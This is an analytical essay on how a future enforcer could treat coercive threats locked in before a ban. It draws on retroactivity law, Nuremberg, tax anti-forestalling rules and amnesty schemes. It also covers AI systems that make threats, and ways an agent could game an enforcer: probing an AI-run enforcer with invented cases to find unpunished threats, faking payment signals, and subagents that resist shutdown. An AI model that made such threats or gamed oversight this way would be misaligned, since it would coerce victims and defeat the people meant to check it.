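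Whatever the date, A has to prove that it bound itself before then. A could publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, on a public ledger. If A later reveals the file, anyone can check that it produces the same code, so the file must have existed when A published the code. But this proves only that A had a plan, not that it had built anything. A could also publish codes for a thousand different plans before the date and later reveal whichever one suited it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device, which is hard to fake or hide. Most threats have no equivalent event, so an enforcer may have to exempt an agent only if it can show that its victim knew about the threat before the cut-off date.

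## Applying the ban to earlier threats

An enforcer that decides against an exemption could punish A for what A does after the ban starts in year 5, such as keeping the mechanism switched on. It could also punish A for binding itself in year 1, when nothing forbade it. Most legal systems let a government punish conduct that continues after a ban but not conduct that ended before it.

Lawyers call the principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law. Kreß (2010), in *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege*, grounds it in protection against arbitrary power, fairness, the separation of powers, and the purposes of criminal law. The last of these matters here because a penalty that nobody could foresee can't have deterred anyone. Since 1966 the principle has also been part of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose members may not suspend it even in an emergency.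 The covenant protects human beings, and it is an open question whether similar protection should extend to an AI system that made a threat on its own account.

The principle gives much less protection against orders to pay for damage or hand back gains. In 1798 the US Supreme Court limited the Constitution's ban on retroactive laws to criminal laws, and since 1980 American companies have had to pay to clean up waste they dumped legally decades earlier. So an enforcer that accepted the principle could still make A return the 40 to B and pay to have the mechanism dismantled.

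### Offences that continue

A Georgia man legally bought liquor for his own use, and the sheriff seized it after the state banned possession. In 1925 the US Supreme Court upheld the ban because it punished keeping liquor after the law took effect, whenever the owner had bought it. The Court had reasoned the same way in 1915 about a Missouri railway embankment built before a law required drainage openings. The company owed a penalty for leaving the embankment unchanged after the law was passed.

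A's mechanism is much like the embankment if A can still act on it. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, holds people responsible for failing to act only if they were physically capable of acting. Under that rule, if A destroyed its only key in year 1, it isn't responsible for failing to act in year 5.

Judges sometimes stretch the idea of a continuing offence further. In 1999 Chilean judges treated people who had disappeared after the 1973 coup as victims of a continuing kidnapping, since nobody had found their bodies. This let prosecutors get past an amnesty for crimes committed up to 1978, although the victims were almost certainly dead. The officers could at least have revealed what had happened to the victims. If A has no key and nothing useful to reveal, charging A with a continuing offence would just punish A for what it did in year 1.

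In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of a Czech man who had abused his wife from 2000 to 2006. A new offence of domestic abuse took effect in 2004, and the Czech courts convicted him of it for the whole period. The European Court accepted this because his earlier violence had already been criminal under older laws. By the same reasoning, the enforcer could count A's conduct from year 1 if the threat was already a crime then, but otherwise only from year 5.

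A ban that applies only from year 5 can still hurt A a great deal. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) gives the example of an investment that pays out evenly over thirty years. A tax that starts after the first year, only on later income, isn't formally retroactive, but it affects 29 of the 30 years. A's deadline is the end of year 6, so if B hasn't paid by year 5, a ban on keeping the mechanism could deprive A of the whole 40 without punishing anything it did earlier.

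### The Nuremberg judgment

The best-known argument for going further comes from the trial of the leading Nazis. One charge was planning aggressive war, which the Allies defined as a crime in a charter of 8 August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Twist's thesis on retroactivity at the trial describes the charter as enacted unilaterally. The defence objected that no state had made aggressive war a crime when the defendants planned it, and that no law had defined it, set a penalty for it or created a court to try it.

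The judges answered that the principle was one of justice and did not limit the power of states, according to the official record reproduced by PHDN, a French history website. They thought it would not be unjust to punish people who had attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties, because such people must have known they were doing wrong. The judges relied chiefly on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and many other states had renounced war. The pact named no crime, penalty or court, but neither did the Hague Convention on the conduct of war, and military courts had for years punished soldiers who violated that convention.

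The step from a broken treaty to a personal crime is the weakest part of the argument. States often break treaties without anyone going to prison, and courts had punished soldiers for atrocities but not leaders for starting wars. According to Sellars, Hermann Jahrreiss, a defense lawyer for General Alfred Jodl, led the most sustained attack on the use of the pact. The judges may also have had doubts, since they sentenced nobody to death for aggressive war alone.

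Gallant (2009), in *Nuremberg, Tokyo, and Other Postwar Cases*, defends the Nuremberg judges on the ground that the principle against retroactive punishment was not then a human right that a person could assert against a state or group of states. It is one now, so an enforcer couldn't reuse that argument without setting human-rights treaties aside. The claim that the defendants knew they were doing wrong still has some force. A later tribunal at Nuremberg, in a judgment reproduced by Mazal Library, applied the same reasoning to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

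The "you must have known" argument fits A well only if A's threat was already illegal in year 1, because then A can hardly claim surprise. If the threat was legal at the time, the argument rests only on morality.

Governments could declare now, before an enforcer exists, that coercive threats made by or through AI systems are unlawful, and leave penalties and courts for later. The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact outlawed war in this way, and in 1945 it became the main legal basis for charging German leaders at Nuremberg with waging aggressive war. A declaration couldn't affect threats that already exist, but it would make it harder for anyone who made one afterwards to argue that it was lawful at the time.

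### Agreements that B has already signed

Suppose B gave in during year 2 and signed a treaty promising A 10 a year from year 3 to year 6. Under Articles 64 and 71 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a new peremptory norm ends a treaty that conflicts with it but can leave in place what the parties have already gained. A peremptory norm is a rule that no treaty may override, like the bans on genocide and slavery.

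If a norm against profiting from coercive threats emerged at the start of year 5, B would no longer owe the last 20, but A might keep the 20 that B had already paid. If A had obtained the treaty through a threat of force that was already illegal, the treaty would have been void from the start, and B could ask for the first 20 back.

A threat is usually made by one side, without a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) extend the rule to obligations that a state creates by its own declaration, which also end if they conflict with a new norm. A state that had solemnly promised to ruin B could then no longer claim that it was legally bound to do so, which might matter to an official deciding whether to obey an order to carry out the threat.

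These rules will probably help less than they seem to. Founders can't create a peremptory norm by writing it into their own treaty, because the international community of states as a whole has to accept it, and governments have hardly ever relied on Article 64. Under Article 4, the Convention covers only treaties made after it took effect for the states concerned. Ending B's legal duty to pay also doesn't stop a mechanism that punishes nonpayment. If B stops paying in year 5 while the mechanism is still running, B saves 20 but may lose 100. The enforcer should therefore release B only once it can protect B.

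### Letting agents bear the risk of a ban

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty. People usually make better decisions if they bear the risks of what they build.

In his 2003 article he illustrates this with floods. Suppose a house on a flood plain earns its owner 20 if there is no flood and loses 100 if there is one, and the chance of a flood is 25%. Building loses 10 on average, so nobody should build. If the government promises to cover half of any flood loss, building gains 2.5 on average, so people build, and the government then pays half of the losses its promise caused.

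Compensating people for a change in the law also weakens their incentive to anticipate it. In the timing model, with no fine, A hurries to threaten B if the chance of an enforcer exceeds 0.34. If the enforcer would also pay A 10 for its useless mechanism, that threshold falls to 0.27. Kaplow would treat an exemption much like a payment, since both protect A from the consequences of a foreseeable ban.

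Kaplow also explains when a rule should apply to earlier conduct. If a product was always dangerous and regulators discover this late, makers who expect to pay for past harm will produce less of it from the beginning. If the product became harmful only because of something new, such as a later technology that it interferes with, applying the rule to earlier conduct would discourage making products that harmed nobody at the time. Most coercive threats are like the product that was always dangerous, and A knows its mechanism's purpose better than any regulator does. A small state's threat to ruin an invader is more like the product that became harmful later, because it may have done some good while no enforcer could protect that state.

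Kaplow finds the argument that A relied on the old rules unconvincing because it is circular. People expect protection from legal change only where governments usually give it, so their expectations can't settle whether governments should give it.

His case for letting losses fall depends on the new rule being a good one, because fear of a bad rule discourages harmless conduct. His case also depends on people knowing the enforcer's policy in advance and believing that the enforcer will follow it, which is difficult to arrange.

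### A promise the enforcer will want to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and the Nobel committee cited it when awarding them the economics prize (Nobel Prize 2004). One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so the government should announce that it will never build dams to protect the area. But once the houses are there, dams are worth building. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

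Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each moment, taking what people have already done as given. Let *S* measure how well things go, *x* what agents do before the enforcer arrives, and *π* how harshly it treats old threats. In simplified form, the best policy satisfies

∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂*π*) = 0

The second term is the effect that expecting the policy has on earlier behaviour. An enforcer that takes *x* as given drops this term, because it can no longer change what agents did.

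Punishing earlier threats is useful almost entirely because it deters them, but an enforcer deciding after a threat has been made ignores that benefit. Suppose the chance of an enforcer is 0.8. If A believes there is a 50% chance of a fine of 60 for an old threat, it expects to gain 1 by threatening B before the enforcer arrives and 7.6 by waiting, so it waits. B's average loss falls from 40 to 8. But suppose A made the threat anyway, still controls the mechanism when the enforcer arrives, and has a one in five chance of responding to a fine by carrying out the harm. If the enforcer fined A, B would lose 20 on average and no threat would be prevented, so a kind enforcer would not fine A. Agents can predict this, so they hurry to make threats before the enforcer arrives.

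Punishing threats made before the ban can't deter later ones, because no one can make a threat after the ban starts. Ordinary punishment is different. Prison doesn't undo a burglary, but governments use it partly to deter the next one. Patents, Kydland and Prescott's other example, work similarly. Once an invention exists, it would be best to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose this because nobody would then bother to invent. The enforcer can still protect its reputation, however. As Kaplow notes, people eventually ignore the promises of a government that regularly does something else, and an enforcer that broke its first promise would have trouble getting people to believe its second.

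Some penalties avoid this problem because they still do some good after the enforcer arrives. A fine for carrying out the harm protects B, and so does a monthly fine on an agent that holds a key and won't use it. Making A return the 40 is also credible, since B benefits and will demand it. To stop A from hurrying in the timing model, repayment has to be more likely than a fine of 60 would need to be, but B's pressure may well make it likely enough. Repayment doesn't work when A took something it can't return.

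The Allies' warnings during the Second World War are a rare real test of whether the threat of later punishment deters people. In November 1943, while Germany still controlled most of Europe, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin announced that they would pursue those responsible for atrocities to the ends of the earth. The mass murder continued, but Miklós Horthy, the Hungarian regent, halted the deportation of Jews in July 1944 after further warnings from Roosevelt, appeals from the Pope and the king of Sweden, and the Allied landings in Normandy. By then about 437,000 people had been deported. Historians can't separate the fear of punishment from the other pressures on Horthy, but that fear may have influenced a leader who could see that he was losing.

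### How an enforcer could bind itself before it exists

The founders could write the penalties for old threats into the founding treaty. No one has drafted a treaty against threats, but *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft would regulate existing chips and AI models without punishing anyone for having made them. Governments would have 120 days to register all but the smallest existing clusters of AI chips and move them to declared sites. Developers could keep training older AI models, but only up to a tenth of the computation allowed for a new one.

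The draft also makes its computing limits easy to change. The agency's head could change them at once if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Limits on a new technology need this flexibility, but if six votes could also cancel the penalties for old threats, a threatener would only have to frighten six governments. The founders should make penalties much harder to change than technical limits.

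The enforcer could also publish fixed penalties, such as 60 for binding a threat and another 5 for each month it is kept, with the 60 due only after B is safe. A then can't gain by delaying, and the enforcer has no reason to waive the 60 while B is in danger. Another option comes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed in 1985 appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. The equivalent here would be a prosecutor who dislikes threats and doesn't have to negotiate over dismantling them. B could also have a right to repayment that the enforcer can't sign away.

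All of this assumes that something can hold the enforcer to its word. Schelling's house buyer could bind himself because a court would make him pay his bet. An enforcer stronger than everyone else has no court above it, so it could cancel a bond or dismiss the prosecutor. As its power to punish A grows, others become less able to make it carry out the punishment.

AI systems may offer a way round this, because the enforcer's design could restrain it. Forethought suggests that each power could put the terms of a deal into AI systems that would damage that power if it broke them. An enforcer run by AI systems could apply the published penalties without authority to waive them. Agents could also test such a system during the window, which nobody can do with a future human court. A could give a copy of the system a thousand invented cases and see how it would treat a threat like A's.

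The tests would have to be run on the system that later takes power, and founders could replace it in the meantime. Forethought similarly worries that a rival may be unable to check what self-binding systems really do. Testing also helps people who want to make threats, since A could use its thousand cases to search for a kind of threat that the system never punishes.

An enforcer that can't show mercy is itself a locked-in threat. Suppose A doesn't know about the enforcer's rule and builds a mechanism that carries out the harm if anyone ever fines A. Both sides are then bound, as in any commitment race, and B loses 100. If A had known about the rule first, A would have gained nothing by building the mechanism. The founders should therefore publish their rules as early as possible and allow the enforcer to delay when a victim is in danger.

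### Rules written against rivals

The most serious objection to applying the ban to earlier threats is that the enforcer's founders will know who made each one. They can call their own arsenals defensive and write penalties that target their rivals. Kaplow gives governments' tendency to single out unpopular groups and political opponents as one reason to protect people from changes in the law, and thinks it may be the best explanation for constitutional bans on retroactive punishment.

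The Nuremberg charter covered only people who had acted for the European Axis countries, even though the Soviet Union, which helped to judge them, had itself invaded Poland and Finland in 1939. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, said that the law must also condemn aggression by the nations sitting in judgment. None of the four powers that ran the tribunal has ever faced an international court for the crime of aggression.

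Bias would also undermine deterrence. If A expects the founders to fine it the same amount whether or not it has made a threat, it will hurry to make one just as readily as if there were no fine. A fine deters only to the extent that guilty agents are more likely to pay it than innocent ones.

If A expects unfair treatment, it also has a reason to fight the enforcer's creation, perhaps by using its threats. The draft treaty on superintelligence would make outsiders strongly fear such treatment. It reserves five of the council's 15 seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it would let members sabotage or bomb AI hardware in countries that never signed. Its drafters' reason is that they think a single violation anywhere could kill everyone, but breaking a ban on threats would usually be less dangerous.

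The founders would be more believable if they dismantled their own threats first, or gave outsiders some of the judges' seats. Agreeing on the rules before any power has locked in a threat would help even more, because no power would yet know whether they would help or hurt it.

### Backdating to the announcement

A milder approach is to make the ban apply from the day the founders announce it, even if enforcement starts years later. British governments do this with taxes, through anti-forestalling rules. On 22 April 2009 the government announced that from April 2011 people earning £150,000 or more would begin to lose the higher rates of tax relief on pension contributions. To stop them from paying in as much as possible before then, the government applied interim limits from the day of the announcement, although Parliament didn't pass them until July.

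Suppose someone earning £200,000 normally paid £10,000 a year into a pension in monthly instalments, and decided to pay in £100,000 before the change. At 40%, the tax relief would have been worth £40,000. Under the interim rules, regular contributions kept their full relief, and so did other payments up to a total of £20,000. The remaining £80,000 was charged at 20%, or £16,000, which removed the gain from paying early. In December the government extended the rules to people earning £130,000 or more. A new government then dropped the original plan before April 2011 and replaced it with a lower limit on everyone's contributions, so the change that the interim rules were meant to protect never took effect.

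A ban backdated to an announcement at the start of year 3 would cover C, and C couldn't claim it had no warning. Once C had made its threat, the enforcer would still be tempted to let C off, but would find that harder to justify.

An important weakness of the comparison is that in 2009 everyone knew that the tax authority existed and that the government had a majority in Parliament. Powers that announce a future ban on threats may never manage to create the enforcer, and C may bet that they won't. A vague announcement could then do harm, because agents would learn from it that a ban is possible without being convinced that it will apply to earlier threats.

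Backdating the ban to its announcement still leaves a race to lock in threats before that date. The timing model for an unknown arrival date still applies, with the announcement in place of the enforcer's arrival. With a 20% chance of an announcement each year and no penalty for threats made before it, A binds itself in year 1. Backdating is still an improvement, because a few leaders can prepare an announcement in secret, while an enforcer takes years to build openly.

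A plan is harder to keep secret when it has public supporters. Britain's Labour Party had promised for years to charge value-added tax on private school fees. After it won the July 2024 election, the new government announced that the tax would start in January 2025 and would also cover fees for later terms paid from 29 July 2024. Some parents had already paid years of fees in advance, and the tax did not apply to those payments if they were genuine. An enforcer that people had discussed for a decade would face the same problem, because people could lock in threats before it announced a cutoff date.

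The founders could reduce it by giving notice long before they have a detailed plan. On 2 December 2004 the British minister Dawn Primarolo warned that the government would close down any new scheme for avoiding tax on pay, whatever its form, and would backdate the change to that day if necessary. In 2006 Parliament backdated a law against schemes involving share options to that date. Major powers could likewise announce that any future ban on threats will apply from the day of the announcement, without waiting to agree on an enforcer.

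Even this can't cover a threat that A made before anyone gave notice. Going back further means penalising A without warning. British governments have promised since 2011 to do this with taxes only in wholly exceptional circumstances. Parliament had done it in 2008 to people who had avoided income tax for years through partnerships in the Isle of Man. One of them, Robert Huitson, sued and lost, partly because earlier legislation had shown that the government would not tolerate such schemes. If no government had objected to A's kind of threat by year 1, the enforcer would lack even that justification.

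## Amnesty for those who disclose and dismantle

An amnesty forgives A on the condition that its mechanism is dismantled, whereas an exemption leaves the mechanism in place. The amnesty excuses A for binding itself in year 1 and for keeping the threat in force until the enforcer makes its offer, but not for keeping it in force afterwards. Like an exemption, it weakens deterrence somewhat, but it also frees B from the threat. The enforcer has to decide what A must disclose, how to check it, who dismantles the mechanism, who ends up with the 40, and what happens to agents that refuse.

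### Disclosure, checking and dismantling

South Africa set the best-known disclosure condition for amnesty after apartheid. Under the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995), a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted amnesty for crimes with a political objective if the applicant made "a full disclosure of all relevant facts". The commission published the applicants' names and what they had done, and nobody could prosecute or sue those who received amnesty, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty*. An applicant who hid part of the story could lose the amnesty for that crime. The committee received 7,127 applications before the deadline, according to the commission's final report. It granted fewer than one in five, partly because many applicants were prisoners whose crimes were not political.

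For a threat, full disclosure would have to cover the mechanism's design, location and triggers, any copies, and everyone who helped to build it. Publishing these details would teach others how to build such a mechanism, so the enforcer could announce that the threat existed and keep the design secret. A may also fear that the enforcer will use the information against A. *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* (Sanchez Villalba, 2017) describes a similar problem with tax evaders. Some economists want governments to promise not to use what people reveal in an amnesty, but such a promise is hard to keep because the information may be the most valuable thing the amnesty produces. An enforcer would do better to promise only that it won't use A's disclosures to punish A, so it could still use them against similar mechanisms.

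A could also declare one mechanism and hide a spare. Suppose the spare would bring A another 40 if inspectors miss it and a fine of 60 if they find it. A hides the spare unless the inspectors have at least a 40% chance of finding it. If discovery also revives the fine that the amnesty waived, A stands to lose 120, and a 25% chance is enough to deter A.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the largest test of having owners declare and destroy their weapons. A country that joins has 30 days to declare its stockpile and must destroy it while international inspectors watch. The treaty doesn't punish anyone for having made the weapons. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and all of it has been destroyed. But the United States destroyed its last weapons only in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Each country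 must also pay to destroy its own weapons, and Russia needed foreign money to do so. Dismantling can therefore take decades even when the owner cooperates, and the enforcer would have to keep B safe in the meantime.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which foreign ships had carried away by mid-2014. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a declared stockpile is gone than to confirm that the government declared everything, and a software mechanism would be easier to hide than sarin.

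### Who keeps the 40

In the timing model, B pays before the enforcer arrives, so an amnesty has to settle what happens to the money. If A can accept an amnesty and keep the 40, it faces no fine, and as before it hurries when the chance of an enforcer, *p*, is above about 0.34. If the enforcer also pays A 20 to dismantle the mechanism, A hurries when

25 + 20*p* > 38(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 0.22. If A has to return the 40, hurrying is worth 25 − 40*p*, which is always less than 38(1 − *p*), so A waits.

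A will accept that last offer only if A thinks the chance of a fine is above two thirds, because returning the money costs 40 and refusing has an expected cost of 60 times that chance.

| Terms of the amnesty | A hurries if the chance of an enforcer is above | A accepts if the chance of a fine for refusing is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the 40 and receives 20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A keeps the 40 | 0.34 | 0 |
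| A keeps 15 and returns 25 | Never | 0.42 |
| A returns all 40 | Never | 0.67 |

The third row may be the best compromise. A loses 15 to mistakes when it hurries, so it would only break even under an amnesty that lets it keep 15. That gives A no reason to rush, and A will accept the amnesty at a much lower chance of a fine than if it had to return everything. But an enforcer would struggle to find the right figure, because only A knows how much it lost by hurrying. If A also had to spend 10 on dismantling, the chance of a fine would need to be above 0.58 in the third row and 0.83 in the fourth.

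The last two rows depend on a credible fine. If A thinks the chance of a fine is only 10%, it will return nothing, and it will hurry when *p* is above 0.41, just as it would without an amnesty offer.

If B hasn't paid when the enforcer arrives, A has nothing to return. By accepting an amnesty, A gives up only the hope of a payment that the enforcer would probably take away again. Like a release clause, the prospect of an amnesty can also help B hold out, in this case if B thinks A is more than 60% likely to accept one before the deadline.

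Existing amnesties treat the gains from wrongdoing in different ways. A typical tax amnesty waives fines and penalties, but the evader must still pay the tax (Erdogdu 2022). In the United States, a company that escapes prosecution by confessing to price-fixing must do what it can to repay its victims. If it cooperates with customers who sue, it owes them only the damage it caused, while other members of the cartel can owe three times the damage.

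South Africa's amnesty did the opposite, because victims lost the right to sue. The state later paid each victim the commission had recognised a single grant of 30,000 rand, far less than the commission had recommended. An enforcer that copied this would let A keep B's money and make everyone else pay B back. B would still do better than under an exemption, but A would get the outcome in the second row of the table, which gives A a reason to act before the enforcer takes power.

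### What happens to agents that refuse

Two trials in 1996 showed South Africans what they might risk by not seeking amnesty. A court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had run a police death squad, and sentenced him to life in prison plus 212 years. Another court acquitted the former defence minister Magnus Malan and others of murder. Many police officers then applied for amnesty but very few senior soldiers did, and observers often attribute this to the two verdicts. The police and the army differed in other ways, so the verdicts can't explain everything. The soldiers turned out to be right that they faced little risk of prosecution. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, and hardly any came to court in the next twenty years. In 2025 the government set up an inquiry into whether officials had blocked them.

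Argentina gives a cleaner comparison, because it ran three tax amnesties within seven years. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo 2025) found that the amnesties of 2009 and 2013–15 uncovered assets worth between 0.5% and 1.3% of GDP. The 2016 amnesty uncovered 21%, or $117 billion, from about 255,000 people and companies. Its terms were no more generous, with a top penalty of 15% of the assets disclosed, compared with 8% in 2009 and nothing in 2013–15.

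The biggest change was that evaders expected to be caught. By 2016 Argentina had signed agreements to exchange financial information with Switzerland, Uruguay and the United States, and a huge leak from a Panamanian law firm had just shown that offshore secrets could come out. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think this was probably the most important factor, though they can't separate it from others, such as heavy advertising and a new government that rich people trusted. The fear of being caught can't be the whole explanation, because people also disclosed assets inside Argentina worth more than 3% of GDP, and the country hadn't become any better at finding those.

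The agreements didn't start to work until 2018, and Argentina has prosecuted very few offshore evaders since. People disclosed in 2016 because of what they believed about the future. An enforcer that is still being built might likewise persuade some threateners to come forward before it can catch them, but those who do could later be treated worse than they were promised. Argentina's government had promised to abolish its wealth tax, but it withdrew the promise in December 2018, and the next government raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%. The people who had disclosed the most paid a large part of the tax.

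A threatener that has dismantled its mechanism would be in a similar position, because it would have no leverage left to hold the enforcer to the deal. Dismantling in stages would help, with the enforcer confirming part of the waiver at each stage. A would then keep some leverage until the end, but B would remain under threat for longer.

A laboratory experiment summarised by Sanchez Villalba supports the idea that amnesty and punishment work best together. James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck found in 1990 that people paid less tax after an amnesty alone, but that an amnesty followed by tougher enforcement made them pay more than tougher enforcement alone did. The groups had only five people each, so one player's choices could easily influence the others.

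### The first to confess

The enforcer may find it hard to convince A that the chance of a fine is above two thirds. Competition authorities face the same difficulty with cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to keep prices high. They make each member afraid that another will confess first, because the first company to confess can escape punishment entirely and later ones get a smaller reduction or none. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers €2.9 billion for a cartel that a fifth, MAN, had reported. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

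Suppose A and a partner each gained 40 from a joint threat, and the enforcer has only a 30% chance of discovering it. Under an amnesty, the first to confess returns its 40, and the other then pays a fine of 60 for certain. Without a partner, A would not confess, because the fine would cost it only 18 on average. With a partner, A does better to confess if it thinks the partner is more than 52% likely to do so. Each may then confess mainly because it expects the other to.

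In 1993, the United States began to offer automatic immunity to the first cartel member to confess, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy cut the rate at which new cartels formed by about 59% and raised the rate of detection by about 62%. Because nobody can count the cartels that were never found, the number of discoveries alone can't show that fewer cartels formed, and both estimates depend on a model of how cartels behave.

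A race to confess needs at least two parties who know about the threat and can prove it. An AI system that built its mechanism alone has no partner who might confess first. But most mechanisms probably need help from others, such as a supplier, a company that hosts a subagent, or an employee of the developer. An enforcer could offer these helpers immunity, or a reward, well before it offers anything to A. European cartel rules similarly deny full immunity to a company that coerced others into joining.

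### Amnesties that people expect

An amnesty that people expect can cause the conduct it forgives. In *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991), people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely. *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* (Ross and Buckwalter, 2013), a study of 106 state tax amnesties between 1982 and 2011, also finds the effect in the accounts of American states. A state usually debates and advertises an amnesty for months before it begins, so a firm that would otherwise take out a loan can stop paying its taxes instead and settle up during the amnesty.

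In 81 of the 106 programmes, the state excluded recent debts, typically those less than about eight months old. States seem to have done this mainly to spare their staff extra work or because they were copying an earlier programme, so the comparison with the other 25 is fairly informative. Tax revenue before the amnesty was higher where the state excluded recent debts. Ross and Buckwalter estimate that people had held back on purpose between 4% and 6% of what an average amnesty collected, or between 13% and 17% with a different statistical method.

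Those shares are hard to reconcile with the regressions behind them. Under the usual interpretation, the first set of estimates implies that revenue was about 3% to 5% higher where recent debts were excluded, yet an average amnesty brought in only 0.7% of revenue. The estimates probably include the effects of other factors, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

South Africa shows how hard it is to keep such an exclusion. Its interim constitution called for a "firm cut-off date" before 6 December 1993, according to the text reproduced by the public broadcaster SABC. This left out white extremists accused of bombings around the April 1994 election, as The Independent reported that year. Nelson Mandela at first refused to change the date because he didn't want the government to seem soft on crime. In December 1996 he gave way to requests from the commission's leaders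 and from Constand Viljoen, a retired general who led a white nationalist party. The Office of the President's *Extension of Deadlines for Amnesty* called this one of his most difficult decisions. The new date, 10 May 1994, required a constitutional amendment. It covered the bombings, and a new wave of applications followed.

The bombers can't have counted on this, since the change came more than two years after their attacks. But future offenders could learn from it that a cut-off date written into a constitution will be moved if those it excludes have a powerful advocate. Excluding C, which bound itself during the window, would also leave C with a live mechanism and no amnesty for dismantling it. A harsher amnesty might be easier to keep to than a flat refusal. If C had to return the 40 and pay 10 more, it would accept once the chance of a fine was above 0.83, and it would still be worse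 off for having rushed to bind itself.

The enforcer also has to resist making a second offer. Suppose the chance of a fine for refusing is 0.8, so that A expects to lose 48 by refusing and accepts an amnesty that costs it 40. A does better to wait if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the enforcer will later let it keep the money. South Africa extended its deadline for amnesty applications twice, from December 1996 to May 1997 and then to the end of September.

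Evidence on repeated amnesties is mixed. Sanchez Villalba studied the Argentine province of Tucumán, which used tax amnesties as a regular source of income between 1978 and 1999. Each amnesty brought some payments forward but left the long-run total unchanged, although most economists would expect people to stop paying and wait for the next one. The study had no figures for audits, and if the province rarely caught evaders, they had little reason to wait for an amnesty. The IMF's *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) concluded that short amnesties are unlikely to raise enough to justify the risk to later compliance. An enforcer has one advantage over a tax office, because it needs each mechanism dismantled only once, while a tax office needs people to pay every year.

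### Rulers who no longer dare to leave

Exile has often worked as an informal amnesty, in which a ruler gives up power and in return lives safely abroad. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) examines what happened when international courts made exile less safe, comparing leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who hadn't. The two groups used to go into exile at almost the same rate. More recently, leaders who had presided over atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so.

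Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* treats the arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 as the turning point, because it was the first time a foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes. Other rulers could hardly have predicted the arrest, which makes it easier to tell cause from coincidence. Leaders who weren't guilty of such crimes serve as a check, because they too should have stayed at home more often if exile had become less attractive for some general reason, such as fewer friendly hosts.

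Krcmaric argues that leaders guilty of atrocities who can't leave safely keep fighting civil wars they would otherwise have abandoned. But leaders also know that atrocities will leave them without a safe exit, so fewer should commit them. A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) accepted that wars might last longer, and perhaps be less violent, but said this was no reason for governments to give up on accountability.

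Individual cases are mixed. Joseph Kony, the leader of a Ugandan rebel army, refused to sign a peace agreement in 2008 while the International Criminal Court wanted him for war crimes. Charles Taylor left Liberia in 2003 for a promised refuge in Nigeria, but Nigeria handed him over three years later, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Anyone offered a safe exit since then has had reason to doubt the offer. Exile is still possible for a ruler whose protector ignores the courts, as it was for Bashar al-Assad, who fled to Moscow in December 2024.

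A threatener who is refused amnesty is in a similar position. Suppose the victim of each threat loses 40, and refusing amnesty adds a one in five chance that the threatener carries out a harm of 100. The victim then loses 60 on average, so refusing amnesty is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a third of threats. An enforcer could instead grant amnesty only to threateners who return the 40, which leaves the victim roughly where it started and the threatener with no gain from the threat. A dictator can't bring back the people he killed, so peace and deterrence conflict more sharply for atrocities than for most threats that haven't been carried out.

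### When the mechanism has no way to stop

A might want to accept the amnesty but be unable to dismantle the mechanism, because it was built without a release clause and A kept no key. If the amnesty requires dismantling, A gains nothing by coming forward. Yet A's knowledge could help B a great deal. If an attempt to disable the mechanism has a 50% chance of setting it off, B does better to pay the 40 than to try. If A's explanation cuts that chance to 10%, B can make the attempt, and its expected loss falls from 40 to 10.

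The enforcer should therefore forgive A in return for whatever help A can still give. Since A may still have a hidden off switch, the enforcer should waive the fine only if the danger passes without harm. This also gives an agent without a switch a reason to explain everything. Some honest makers will be fined for a failure they couldn't prevent, though they did build the mechanism that caused it.

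The simplest way to make the mechanism stand down may be to meet its condition. If it stands down when 40 arrives in A's account, A can send B the 40 and B can send it back. Nobody loses anything or has to touch the mechanism. A knows what the sensor detects, so A may also be able to fake the signal that the payment has arrived. A careful threatener would anticipate both tricks, and might have built the mechanism to reject money that came from A. But most makers will have expected only their victims to cheat, and it is much harder to build a mechanism that can detect every kind of cheating by its own maker.

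Some demands have no such shortcut. If the mechanism fires whenever B builds a certain weapon, B has to go without the weapon until the mechanism breaks or someone disables it. The amnesty could then require A to pay B for each year of waiting, 4 a year in the earlier example, and to tell inspectors everything it knows about the mechanism. A subagent with fixed instructions is harder still to disable, because it may resist. A can at least reveal where the subagent keeps its money, which companies host it and what it would accept as proof that B had complied.

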